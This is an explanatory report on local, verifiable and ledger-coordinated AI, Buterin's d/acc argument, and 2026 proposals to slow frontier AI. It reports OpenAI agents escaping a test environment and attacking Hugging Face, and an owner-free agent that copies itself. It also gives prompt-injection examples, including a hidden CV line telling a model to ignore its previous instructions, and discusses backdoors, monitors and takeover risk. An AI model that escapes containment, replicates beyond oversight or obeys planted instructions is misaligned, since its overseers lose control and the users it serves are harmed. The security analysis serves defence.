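# User-controlled AI: running models locally, verifying them, and coordinating them on shared ledgers

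## What local, verifiable and ledger-coordinated AI mean

User-controlled AI is a loose term for language-model systems that run on their users' own machines, whose workings other people can check, and that coordinate with one another without a company as intermediary. Most people instead use AI through a company's website or app. The company's computers produce the answers, and the company chooses the model and sets the terms of use.

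Much of the interest in an alternative comes from the community around Ethereum, a public network on which people hold money and run programs without a bank or a hosting company. Fortune (2026) described that community as passionate about decentralization and mistrustful of formal authority, and said the same idealism had made it slow to fix obvious problems. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported that in February 2026 Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, named tools for using AI privately as one of four areas in which AI and Ethereum could be developed together.

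A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. People who work with ledgers also use "token" for a tradeable unit of money, so this report calls those units "coins" to avoid confusion. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer, which doesn't change its weights.

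An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files, email or a wallet. For example, an agent can open a rail company's site, choose a train to Lyon and pay for the ticket, whereas a chatbot would only list the trains. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) dates the shift from chatbots to agents to around the start of 2026.

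### Booking a train through a company's cloud

Suppose a user has connected her calendar, email and bank card to a company's agent, and she types "book me a train". Her request goes to the company's servers, along with whatever the agent needs to act on it. Encryption protects it from eavesdroppers on the way, but an ordinary service decrypts it on arrival because the model works on readable text. So the company can see where she is going, when, and probably why. It may promise to delete the record, but *TRUST* (2026), a paper that proposes a decentralized way of auditing AI, argues that users cannot verify claims about data handling, which is true for an ordinary service.

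The next step is inference, where the company can change the model without telling her. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for making commercial AI services checkable, lists several changes a provider could make. It could switch to a smaller model when traffic is heavy, run a copy of the advertised model with its numbers rounded more coarsely, give the model less text to work from, reduce its reasoning budget, or reuse a stored answer to a similar earlier request. Each change saves the provider money, and if the provider makes it only occasionally, nobody can tell from the text alone. The list is not evidence that any particular company does these things. A company could also leave the weights unchanged but alter the probabilities of particular words as the model writes, for example to favour one ticket seller. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), which covers this kind of undisclosed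 steering, argues that observing a service's answers from outside cannot in general show which part of the system caused a slant.

The company can also deny her access by closing her account or not serving her country, and an outage can interrupt her access for an afternoon. The rail company and the card issuer can each refuse to do their part too.

Suppose the agent books Saturday when her calendar had Friday. She can complain to the AI company under terms the company wrote, try the rail company, or dispute the charge with her bank. According to *TRUST*, central providers control access, define safety standards and adjudicate disputes, all without accountability. "Without accountability" goes too far, since she may also be able to turn to a consumer regulator or the courts. Still, the AI company would be the first to judge her complaint against it.

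### The same booking on the user's own machine

Now she installs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts such models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. The model runs locally, meaning on hardware she controls, so no AI company sees her request. This removes the observer that saw the most, but the rail company still needs her name and destination, and any web search the agent makes still goes to a search engine.

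Nobody can swap a model that a user runs locally without her knowledge, but she also has nobody to repair it for her, and she inherits whatever its makers put into it. Buterin points out that almost all open models are open-weight but not open source. Their makers may keep the training data and code secret, so they could have trained in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that serves their interests when a certain trigger appears.

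A private model can still be careless. If a user says "Book me a train" and the calendar does not supply a destination, the model should ask for one. *System 1 agents* (2026), a paper on agents for clinical and other sensitive data, tested locally run language models and found invented values in 5.5 to 19.7% of their tool calls (roughly, filled-in forms that a model passes to another program). When a request lacked a required value, the models made one up in as many as 62.1% of cases. The paper proposes an agent that never generates text. It leaves the missing field empty and asks the user a ready-made question, and it invented nothing in 10,888 calls. The designers ran these tests themselves, and they concede that their agents make other errors. Even as a worst case, the 62.1% rate should worry anyone about to give a model access to a wallet.

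The agent also has to read web pages, which opens it to prompt injection, in which a model treats text planted in a page, message or file as an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. Database software can keep commands apart from data, but a language model receives both as one run of tokens and only ever predicts the next one. David C therefore suspects that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and he advises designers to limit what the whole system can do with fixed rules outside the model. Cloud agents have the same weakness, but an agent on a laptop may be on the same machine as all of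 the user's files, and she has to secure it herself.

She could still pay by card, but in the fully user-controlled version her agent pays over a shared ledger, usually a blockchain. This is a record with no single owner that many computers keep jointly under common rules. If she sends the seller forty dollars' worth of coins, all of those computers lower her balance and raise the seller's, and none of them can delete the entry alone. The coins would be stablecoins, which are meant to hold the value of a currency. USDC, for example, tracks the US dollar, so a forty-dollar ticket would cost about forty USDC this week and next.

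A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that holds and pays out money by fixed rules. One such program could block any payment that would take her agent's spending above sixty dollars a day, no matter what the agent has read on the web. Another could provide escrow, in which a third party or a smart contract holds money until the parties have met agreed conditions. It would hold her forty coins until the seller delivers a ticket number.

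No AI company can refuse her now, but the seller still can, and will have to if it takes only cards. If she gets a Saturday ticket, the smart contract can confirm that a ticket number arrived, but it has no record that she wanted Friday. Someone has to judge whether she got the ticket she asked for, and both sides must have agreed beforehand on who. She now has an arbitrator she helped choose instead of a company's complaints desk, or no one to appeal to if she forgot to choose one.

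### Location, checking and coordination

The features of the second booking don't have to occur together. Where a model runs, what outsiders can check about it, and who coordinates its dealings with others are separate matters, and real systems have one without the others. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, uses one of its six axes only for where an agent runs (the user's own device, a server the user manages, a vendor's cloud, or inside another application) and has separate axes for security and human control.

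Google's Chrome browser includes a model that runs locally but otherwise has little in common with user-controlled AI. Chrome stores Gemini Nano, a small Google model, on users' computers as a file of more than 4 GB. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed the complaint that Chrome never asks users whether they want it. Google replied, as 9to5Google (2026) also reported, that it has offered the model since 2024, that the model supports scam detection without sending data to the cloud, and that in February it began rolling out a setting to remove the model. Even if all of that is true, Google still chooses the model and updates it.

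Someone who deliberately downloads an open-weight model can compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the makers published. A match means she has the same file they released, though that file could still contain a backdoor.

The opposite arrangement, in which a company owns and runs the model and outsiders can check something about it, usually depends on special hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor built to keep the data and code inside it hidden from the machine's owner. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which program it is running. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, sets out how the check works, and it carries over easily to the train. Before sending a passport number to an agent in a data centre, the user's laptop sends a random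 number. The processor returns a signed report that contains this number and a hash of the program it started. The laptop then checks three things:

- that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer;
- that the hash matches a program on a list the user trusts;
- that the random number is the fresh one, which rules out an old report played back.

Bicakci notes that Microsoft's Azure runs a language-model service on this principle, with a public policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a chat system designed so that the operator of a remote model never sees readable prompts. Users of such services have evidence about what happens to their data, but the company still owns the machines, sets the price and can turn them away. Users also have to trust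 the maker of the chip. Buterin recommends TEEs but warns that they "get broken all the time".

Mathematics can replace some of that trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A traveller could prove that she holds a valid railcard without giving her name or the card's number. In principle, a company could prove, without disclosing the weights, that its advertised model produced an answer. But Bicakci judged in April 2026 that generating such proofs was still prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. *FlashProve-Next* is one attempt to make proofs practical for commercial services.

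AI agents can coordinate over a ledger without running locally or being verified. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 papers and 70 Ethereum standards and proposals on the subject and presents a formal model of how agents and ledgers interact. In that model, an agent consists of an identifier on the ledger, cryptographic keys, a list of declared capabilities, a level of autonomy and a reference to the underlying AI, which may be opaque. A transaction can come with a mathematical proof, a hardware attestation or the "null proof", which means no verification. So a ledger may accurately record that a certain key signed for the train ticket even though the party behind the key is a company's secret model in a data centre, or a person.

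Xia and colleagues also see a trade-off, with each gain in what the software can do making it harder to check. Developers could formally verify the old rule-based bots against their specifications, but they cannot do this for a language model of 13 billion parameters with current proof systems. A local agent can book a train with a bank card, without using a ledger.

### The right program can still behave badly

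Even a perfect check of which program ran doesn't show whether the program behaves well. Bicakci makes this point about public agencies that use language models to help score grant applications. Attestation can show that an agency ran the approved model and scoring rules on the application as submitted, and that nobody changed the result afterwards. It can't show that the score was a sensible one, so a poorly trained model would pass every time if it had been approved. Proofs of inference have the same limit. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines the correct output as the one that a given model produces for a given query, so a false answer counts as correct if the model really gives it.

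Suppose the train agent runs in a TEE, reads a travel page containing a planted instruction to buy the most expensive ticket from a certain seller, and buys it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) defines its attestation of inference as a signed statement that the committed model produced this output from the committed inputs under a given system prompt (the standing instructions). That statement is true of this purchase, because the page with the planted instruction was one of the inputs. The same design adds a second model as a monitor, which judges whether an output leaks private inputs, and the hardware signs that verdict too. The signature shows that this monitor gave this verdict on this output, but the verdict can still be wrong.

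Judging behaviour takes tests and auditors. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* sketches a framework in which hardware attests the serving software, the weights and the rules for choosing and filtering words, and a log records every change to those rules. Independent auditors then examine whether this configuration fits the company's declared behaviour. Their findings are of little use to a person booking a train unless that person knows that the model handling the booking is the one the auditors tested. Attestation or a proof can establish this for a remote service. For an open-weight model on a laptop, comparing its hash with the tested model's is enough, provided someone has done the testing.

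## Buterin's argument for choosing a direction over speed

Anatoly Yakovenko, co-founder of Solana, a ledger that competes with Ethereum, suggested that Vitalik Buterin "work on AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Buterin replied on X on 9 February 2026. According to erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, a detailed but unofficial summary of the post, he appreciated the compliment but thought the phrase contained a basic mistake. He spent the rest of the post describing what he would rather see people build.

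### The steps of the argument

Buterin didn't number his premises, but his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. "Work on AGI" names a field without a direction. It is like saying that Ethereum's developers are "working in finance" or "working on computing".
2. If a developer only does what everyone else in the field is doing, someone else would do the same thing about two months later.
3. So the main difference she makes by joining is that she ends up at the top instead of them.
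4. What people build matters more than who builds it first.
5. Developers should therefore choose what to build, and judge it by the future it leads to.

RNWY's *Vitalik Buterin Says the AI Agent Economy Needs Reputation Infrastructure* (2026), a vendor blog post, quotes Buterin on the second and third steps. Shibu's *Vitalik Buterin rekindles Ethereum–AI debate with subtle AGI nod* quotes Buterin's conclusion, where he prefers "choosing a positive direction" to "undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow". The fourth step is an assumption his argument depends on, but he doesn't state it in either passage.

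Buterin said a good direction must achieve two things. First, people should keep their freedom and power. This rules out AIs pushing humanity into retirement, as well as a group of humans permanently taking power from everyone else. Second, the world should avoid catastrophe, whether from a superintelligent AI destroying it or from the chaos that follows if attack outpaces defence.

The second step is the most open to doubt. Two months is a figure of speech, and a developer with a two-year lead would change more than one with a two-month lead. The step may also apply to the work Buterin prefers. If private payments for AI services are a good idea, someone else will probably build those too. His argument is therefore strongest if some directions are so neglected that one developer's absence would delay them by years. Buterin (2023) had already written in *My techno-optimism* that the world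 puts too much effort into some kinds of technology and too little into others, and that the pursuit of profit won't correct this automatically.

### What he wants people to build

The first of his four areas is using AI privately, without having to trust a provider. It includes tools for running models locally, research on cryptographic privacy, and ways to pay for remote models without linking one request to the next. For example, a user who needs a larger model than her laptop can run would attach to her request a zero-knowledge proof that she has paid, and the provider would answer without being able to link it to her earlier requests. Her laptop would then check any attestation or proof that the server sent back. According to ForkLog, Buterin said people could build the same things for computing unrelated to language models.

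In the second area, Ethereum becomes an economic layer for agents, which would use the ledger to pay for each other's services, hire each other, put down deposits and eventually settle disputes. For example, a travel agent program could hire a translation program that has deposited five dollars' worth of coins and loses them if it delivers nonsense. Agents with different owners need some way to hold each other to their promises, whereas a company that designs and runs all of its own agents can simply tell them what to do. Buterin's stated aim, in erdscribe's rendering, is to spread authority more widely, and the economy is only a means to that.

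The third area revives an old ideal of the cypherpunks, activists who wanted cryptography to protect people from governments and companies. Buterin pictures a "mountain man" who trusts nobody and verifies everything himself. Nobody lives like this because nobody is going to read all the code they depend on, but a language model could read it for them. For example, a website might offer a ticket for forty coins but send the user's wallet a transaction that also lets the site withdraw everything else. A local model could read the transaction and warn her before she signs. It could also propose transactions, look for flaws in smart contracts, and explain what a mathematical proof about a program does and doesn't guarantee. These uses help only if the model is right, and a model that invents a missing value in a form could also overlook a line in a contract.

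Buterin's last area is better markets and governance. Economists and programmers have designed many ways of making group decisions that work in theory but demand too much attention from participants. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items, and ten items make 1,023 possible bundles, more than anyone will price by hand. Under quadratic voting, people buy votes with a fixed budget of credits and pay the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. This shows how strongly people feel, but a voter facing fifty questions has to spread her budget across all of them. In a decision market, traders might bet on how many people will die on a town's roads if it builds a bypass, and on how many if it doesn't. The town then chooses the option for which the prices predict fewer deaths.

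Buterin thinks language models remove the limit on attention. They would make it easy to fill in a thousand bids, but a model that bids on someone's behalf has to estimate what she wants. If most voters use the same model, its mistakes will skew the result in the same direction instead of cancelling out. In a comment that RNWY reprinted, TknOps.io co-founder Midhun Krishna M said that better interfaces wouldn't be enough and that governance with AI would need identity, reputation and accountability backed by money at stake.

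Buterin stands to benefit from this programme. He co-founded Ethereum and holds a large amount of its coin, and the programme gives the network a purpose at a time when AI draws most of the attention and investment in technology. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask which parts of the programme need Ethereum. Running models locally and checking code don't need it. Agents that trade with each other might, though independent firms already hire one another, pay by bank transfer, and settle disputes through contracts and courts. So the need for an economic layer doesn't by itself show that the layer should be a shared ledger. Shibu also noted that the post contained no concrete roadmap.

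### From techno-optimism to d/acc

Most of these ideas predate the exchange with Yakovenko. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for renewed enthusiasm for technology and the markets that produce it. Buterin responded a month later with *My techno-optimism*. He agreed with much of the manifesto but added that "not just magnitude but also direction matters".

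The essay opens with three drawings, which Buterin later described in an interview with 80,000 Hours as his version of a popular internet meme about a fork in the road. The first drawing represents opponents of technology and shows safety behind and dystopia ahead. The accelerationists' drawing has danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin's own version has danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad.

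Buterin called his position d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He proposed speeding up protective technologies in four fields: large-scale physical defence, defence against disease, cyber defence, and defence against false or misleading information. Politically, he argued that where defence is easy, people can protect themselves without handing power to a strong central authority. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised the essay for bringing together ideas that people often think are in conflict. Its message went beyond "stop", "slow down" or "go faster". That breadth probably helped the essay win readers on both sides, but it also leaves hard cases open, such as a program that finds software flaws, which can help attackers as well as defenders.

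According to RNWY, a January 2024 essay on how AI and ledgers might combine used four categories: AI as a player, an interface, the rules or the objective. A trading bot is a player in a market, and an assistant that explains a transaction is part of the interface. AI becomes part of the rules when a smart contract lets a model decide who gets paid, and it is the objective when people use ledgers to build a model that no single company controls. Buterin's 2026 post uses different categories, drawn as a two-by-two chart with infrastructure and impact on one axis and surviving and thriving on the other.

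By January 2025 Buterin was more worried. BeInCrypto quoted him as saying that AGI looked likely within about three years, with superintelligence perhaps three years after that. He no longer thought that speeding up good technology was enough, as Bitcoinist also reported, and he added legal liability and a way to pause AI hardware to d/acc. What had begun as advice to builders now included restrictions on what others may build. The February 2026 post mostly returns to advising builders.

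Ten days after that post, Buterin applied his argument to a case in his own community. A developer who goes by Sigil had announced an AI agent that earns money, improves itself and copies itself without human help. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports his objection that this lengthens the "feedback distance" between people and AI. He said the result today is useless content, and that with more powerful AI the risk of an irreversible outcome against humanity would rise. He wanted developers to choose a direction instead of trying to "accelerate the exponent even further".

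Sigil's agent complicates Buterin's second area, though. A ledger that lets bots hire bots also lets an agent with no owner earn enough to keep running. A smart contract can limit how much an agent spends, but it can't detect whether anyone is supervising the agent. Buterin will need something other than the ledger if he wants agents that trade to stay close to people.

Buterin has since tried to describe the same goal in less technical language. Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom to act, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a podcast from Andreessen's investment firm.

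### The case for speed

Advocates of speed argue first that better technology would save lives. Andreessen's manifesto says that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Buterin agrees with much of this. In *My techno-optimism*, he points to a chart of life expectancy over the last century. Both world wars and the Spanish flu show up as dips, but the gains from progress in food, sanitation and medicine far outweigh them. He writes that even a ten-year delay would do enormous harm.

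The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faster AI would save 10 million lives a year. A five-year delay would then lead to 50 million more deaths, or about 0.6% of the world's population. If the delay lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.6 percentage points, it would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average and counting only people alive today. So someone who wants speed has to believe that the danger is very small or that delay wouldn't reduce it. Either could be true, but the lives medicine would save aren't evidence for either. Buterin could also reply that choosing a direction doesn't require delaying medicine, since better medicine is among the technologies d/acc would speed up.

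The next argument is that rivals won't wait. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a scenario in which analysts keep telling the US government that if America slows down alone, China will carry on. The blog's author wants an agreement with China for that reason. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want to extend America's lead over China, because a longer lead would give the US more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. They want existing AI to spread faster, but they also want the government to prepare to slow the riskiest research, and they are unsure whether slowing it would do more good than harm.

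A country that wants to stay ahead of its rivals can still choose what to stay ahead in. A government could race to secure its hospitals and power stations, for example. But general models now do so much of the work in software and security that a country with weaker models might also end up with weaker defences. This makes Buterin's distinction between direction and speed harder to maintain where a general model is the main tool for both attack and defence.

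The argument that fits his third step most closely comes from people who fear AI. They agree that someone will build it anyway and conclude that the most important question is who ends up at the top, so it had better be someone careful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises one version, and disagrees with it, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, would prefer a global pause but doubts it will happen. He thinks that in many of the futures that turn out well, the race continues and cautious companies take part. If those companies, or their most worried employees, stopped on their own, he argues, they would lose their influence over how it ends. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

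Wanting to be at the top had sounded like ambition to Buterin, and his February post doesn't address people who want to be there for the sake of safety. He responded to that position later in the year. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, he said a plan in which careful companies take the lead and then push for a worldwide halt depends on several assumptions that may be false. The leader would have to be able to align a very powerful system (make it do what people intend), separate its capabilities from its safety properties, and stay in control under the pressure of a race. If several companies adopted the plan, they would also race each other. Each would treat the others' faster work or weaker safeguards as a threat, and would have reasons to keep secrets and trust fewer people.

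This is a good reply to the plan as a general rule, since every company can think of itself as the careful one. It is less convincing against a single company that already leads, because if that company quit, it might leave the race to companies that worry less.

Yakovenko may not hold any of these views. RNWY, erdscribe and Shibu all mention his suggestion without giving a reason for it, so the idea that "work on AGI" means joining a race comes from Buterin. Yakovenko has explained his thinking about ledgers, though. In a post of 17 January 2026 quoted by BeInCrypto, he wrote, "To not die requires to always be useful." He argued that a network has to keep changing to meet the needs of its developers and users, and he expected AI to help with that work. Buterin, by contrast, hopes to lock Ethereum's rules once they meet certain technical goals.

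If Yakovenko's approach to ledgers carries over to AI, it offers an answer to the first step of Buterin's argument. Users would give work on AGI a direction by paying for whatever solves their problems. But the dangers Buterin has in mind fall largely on other people. A firm that buys a stronger model for its own office doesn't bear the risk that someone else will use the same model to break into a hospital, so customers like it have little reason to steer developers away from that kind of harm.

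### Whether defence can keep up with attack

D/acc assumes that people can push defence ahead of attack if they try. But an attacker often needs only one weakness that the defender hasn't found and fixed, and both can use the same model to look for weaknesses. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's abilities in cybersecurity double every five months. At that rate they grow more than fivefold in a year, and many organisations take longer than that to replace old software.

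Cryptography, one of the technologies Buterin relies on most, came under strain in December 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that American security agencies had issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The government and eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, were urging everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz was waiting for the situation to become clearer before covering it in full. Ledgers use digital signatures to show who may spend which coins, so thieves could empty accounts if those signatures were broken.

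The Ethereum community had anticipated this danger. In February, months before the warning, Buterin was promoting EIP-8141, a proposed change to the network that would let accounts use signatures that resist quantum computers. Once such a defence is available, safety depends on how quickly people adopt it, because an attacker can target whoever is last to switch.

Buterin's answer is partly to favour defences that don't need constant repair. RT's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), an article from Russia's state broadcaster about an X post of 11 July, lists cryptography and the formal verification of software among the tools he thinks worth having however AI develops. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. If the proof is correct, an attacker won't find the kinds of mistake it rules out, however hard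 they search. This works well for a payment program or a lock on a server, provided the specification is right. It does much less for the other fields of d/acc, because nobody can write a specification for healthy lungs or for voters' resistance to deception.

In 2025 Buterin also answered that accelerating the good wasn't enough. This largely conceded the objection, since he wouldn't have asked for a way to pause the hardware if he were sure that defence would win. The rest of his argument is still useful, because even if defence falls behind, a smaller gap leaves people better off. Fist and colleagues, who have no stake in Ethereum, also recommend speeding up the defensive use of AI and technologies that help society recover from disruption.

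### One system far stronger than the rest

Decentralization may not protect against an AI system that becomes far more capable than all others, since it might defeat any number of weaker ones, however widely they are spread. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, gives reasons to take this risk seriously. He expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two, which could soon lead to billions of agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best human experts at almost everything. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even.

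The difficulty for defenders depends on how fast AI improves. The *Singapore Consensus* estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best ones. If abilities double every five months, as in cybersecurity, the best models would be roughly 1.5 to 5 times as capable. Many defenders acting together might cope with that gap, especially if they have verified software and control their own hardware. If AI research speeds up as Christiano expects, a delay of a few months could mean a far larger gap, and having many defenders would then help little.

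Christiano's scenario, in which the danger is a swarm of AI agents acting together, also shows that having many agents is different from spreading power. A million laptops running copies of one model would be physically decentralized, but a hidden flaw in the model might make them all fail at the same moment. The protection Buterin wants would require different models from different makers, as well as different owners.

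Buterin's reply is mostly about preventing such a gap. He told supporters of a careful leader that a closed race can itself produce one dominant system and could leave most countries dependent on a few firms. D/acc would instead spread defensive AI tools so that no organisation has a decisive advantage. EconoTimes reports that he also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights among several jurisdictions. Since a model doesn't work with part of its weights missing, the holders would have to cooperate to run it. It is much less clear how they would train a model under this arrangement, or stop someone from training another elsewhere.

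If the gap opens anyway, he offers little for the short term. The February post mentions people uploading their minds or merging with AI to keep up with entities that think a million times faster, but he placed this in the long run and called it crazy. In July, RT reported, he wasn't sure whether superintelligence was coming in the next few decades or whether people had exaggerated the danger. He remained open to slowing or pausing AI development and proposed that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as a severe economic crisis or a large-scale security threat, that would show whether AI had become dangerous. He also said humanity didn't yet have a fully satisfactory plan for superintelligence.

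## Proposals to slow frontier development, and the obstacle of freely copied models

Buterin's 2025 idea of pausing AI hardware is one of several proposals for slowing frontier development, in which a few well-funded companies train the most capable models. In 2026, employees of those companies published another proposal, as did Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Any slowdown would be easier if only a few organisations could build powerful AI. User-controlled AI would make one harder, because it needs good models that anyone can copy.

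### A weekly signature for every AI chip

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) preferred to start by making people who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. He kept a stronger measure in reserve in case liability wasn't enough. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) describes it as a "soft pause" in industrial hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99%. Buterin had in mind a pause of one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

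Governments would first have to require manufacturers to put a small trusted module in every industrial AI chip. Once a week the module would check for signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, and the chip would stop unless all three had signed. The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so the bodies couldn't keep one company's chips running while stopping its rivals' chips. Buterin suggested that chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would rule out secret permissions.

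The scheme needs few inspectors, because a chip stops without its signatures. But it needs modules that owners can't tamper with, and Buterin's own warning about how often people break TEEs applies here too. Chips sold before the rule took effect would keep running. And since all three bodies have to sign, any one of them could switch off most of the world's AI by not signing.

A 90% cut in computing power would slow progress less than the number suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should be worth a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. At that rate, a developer left with a tenth of its computing power would fall about 11 months behind where it would have been,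 and one left with a hundredth about 22 months. Laptops would be exempt, so people could still run local models on them.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a short statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then move faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

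This proposal wouldn't require anyone to slow down. At first, only the US government would have to agree to anything, although the tools would be of little use without other countries. The letter doesn't specify a duration or a way to check compliance, because the signatories want someone to work those out.

The signatories also disagree about what should follow, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow development, but only weak evidence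 that they want to slow it now.

As a next step, IFP has proposed that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities, and to prepare ways of verifying that each side follows them.

### Amodei's three steps

Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slowdown, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

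He doesn't want companies to stop training. He wants them to take enough time to make their models safe, and he proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, since competition law may forbid rivals from making such agreements.
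3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition here, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei sets no end date, but he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He considers the pause proposed in 2023 premature, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones.

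Amodei would rely on the evaluators to do the checking, and he compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But they can check only companies that let them in. For agreements between countries, he draws on SALT, the arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The New Indian Express finds the comparison weak, because satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Buterin's modules would work inside the data centre, but they can only stop a chip and can't detect what it is computing.

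### Who won't slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a problem in game theory. Two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each gains by racing, whatever the other does, so both race.

Anthropic has already given way to this pressure once. It used to promise that it would stop developing stronger models if its safeguards weren't adequate, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued, much as Scott Alexander does against stopping alone, that if it paused, the least careful developers would set the pace and it could no longer do safety research at the frontier. But competitors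 are usually close, so the new policy will rarely require a pause.

Donald Trump makes the same argument about countries. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that the US must keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that he has played down wider worries about AI and warned that strict rules could slow American progress. At the end of September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, but it is voluntary.

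Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, doubts that the industry needs a collective slowdown. ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that he cited Meta's own decision to hold back a model over safety and security concerns. This shows that a company can delay a launch without a treaty when it finds a fault. It offers little evidence about dangers that appear during training, or about delays so expensive that a company would make them only if its rivals did too. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, signed the employees' letter and wrote that its proposal works only if countries carry it out together.

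China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. China has reason to object, because Amodei pairs his slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports and measures against copying American models, so that the democracies keep their lead. The Brussels Times also notes that China is adding electricity capacity much faster than the US. A slowdown now would limit China just as that advantage began to matter.

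### What has happened since October 2026

Evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have started work at Anthropic. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

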